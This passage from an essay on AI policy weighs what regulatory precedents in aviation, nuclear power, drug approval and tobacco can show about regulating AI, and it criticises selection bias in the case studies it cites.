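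The California report has a version of this problem. Bommasani and colleagues say they focused on moments when regulation could have changed the outcome, which favours cases where regulation mattered. Some readers of a draft complained that the cases were mostly policy successes, though in the tobacco and energy cases governments did too little. But none of the six cases is mainly about a rule that did more harm than good, and encryption controls or nuclear power would have filled that gap.

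*The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), a study by Hansen and Tickner for the European Environment Agency, examined 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation. It found only four clear false alarms, including swine flu. In most of the others, the danger was real, scientists had not settled the question, or governments had never regulated. This is good evidence that critics exaggerate, but it doesn't show what share of all warnings turn out to be false, because the critics chose the cases and could not have included fears that everyone has forgotten.

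Warnings can be worth acting on even if few of them are correct. If one warning in ten is correct, and a precaution would completely prevent the harm, the precaution is worthwhile when the harm would be more than ten times the precaution's cost. But the share of warnings that were correct for other technologies may not apply to AI.

### What precedents can establish

A single success refutes the claim that governments can't control a complicated and profitable technology. Aircraft certification is slow, expensive and partly done by the manufacturers' own employees, yet regulators have kept it going while flying became far safer. Nuclear inspectors have missed secret programmes, but they still make cheating harder. Anyone who opposes AI rules only because they would be cumbersome and miss some violations therefore has to explain why those faults would make regulation fail for AI when they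 didn't for aircraft.

Past regulatory successes, however many, can't show that a particular AI rule would be worth its cost. Governments have controlled nuclear power thoroughly, for example, and may have done more harm than good. A precedent supports an AI rule only to the extent that AI shares the conditions that made the earlier rule work, and those conditions differ from rule to rule. Confidential incident reports helped aviation because similar mistakes recur and companies can learn from each other's, which is already true of AI agents. Nuclear inspections depend on material that inspectors can count, and chips may serve that purpose for only a few years. Drug approval depends on trials that predict what will happen to patients, but AI evaluations can't yet predict nearly as well how a model will behave in use.
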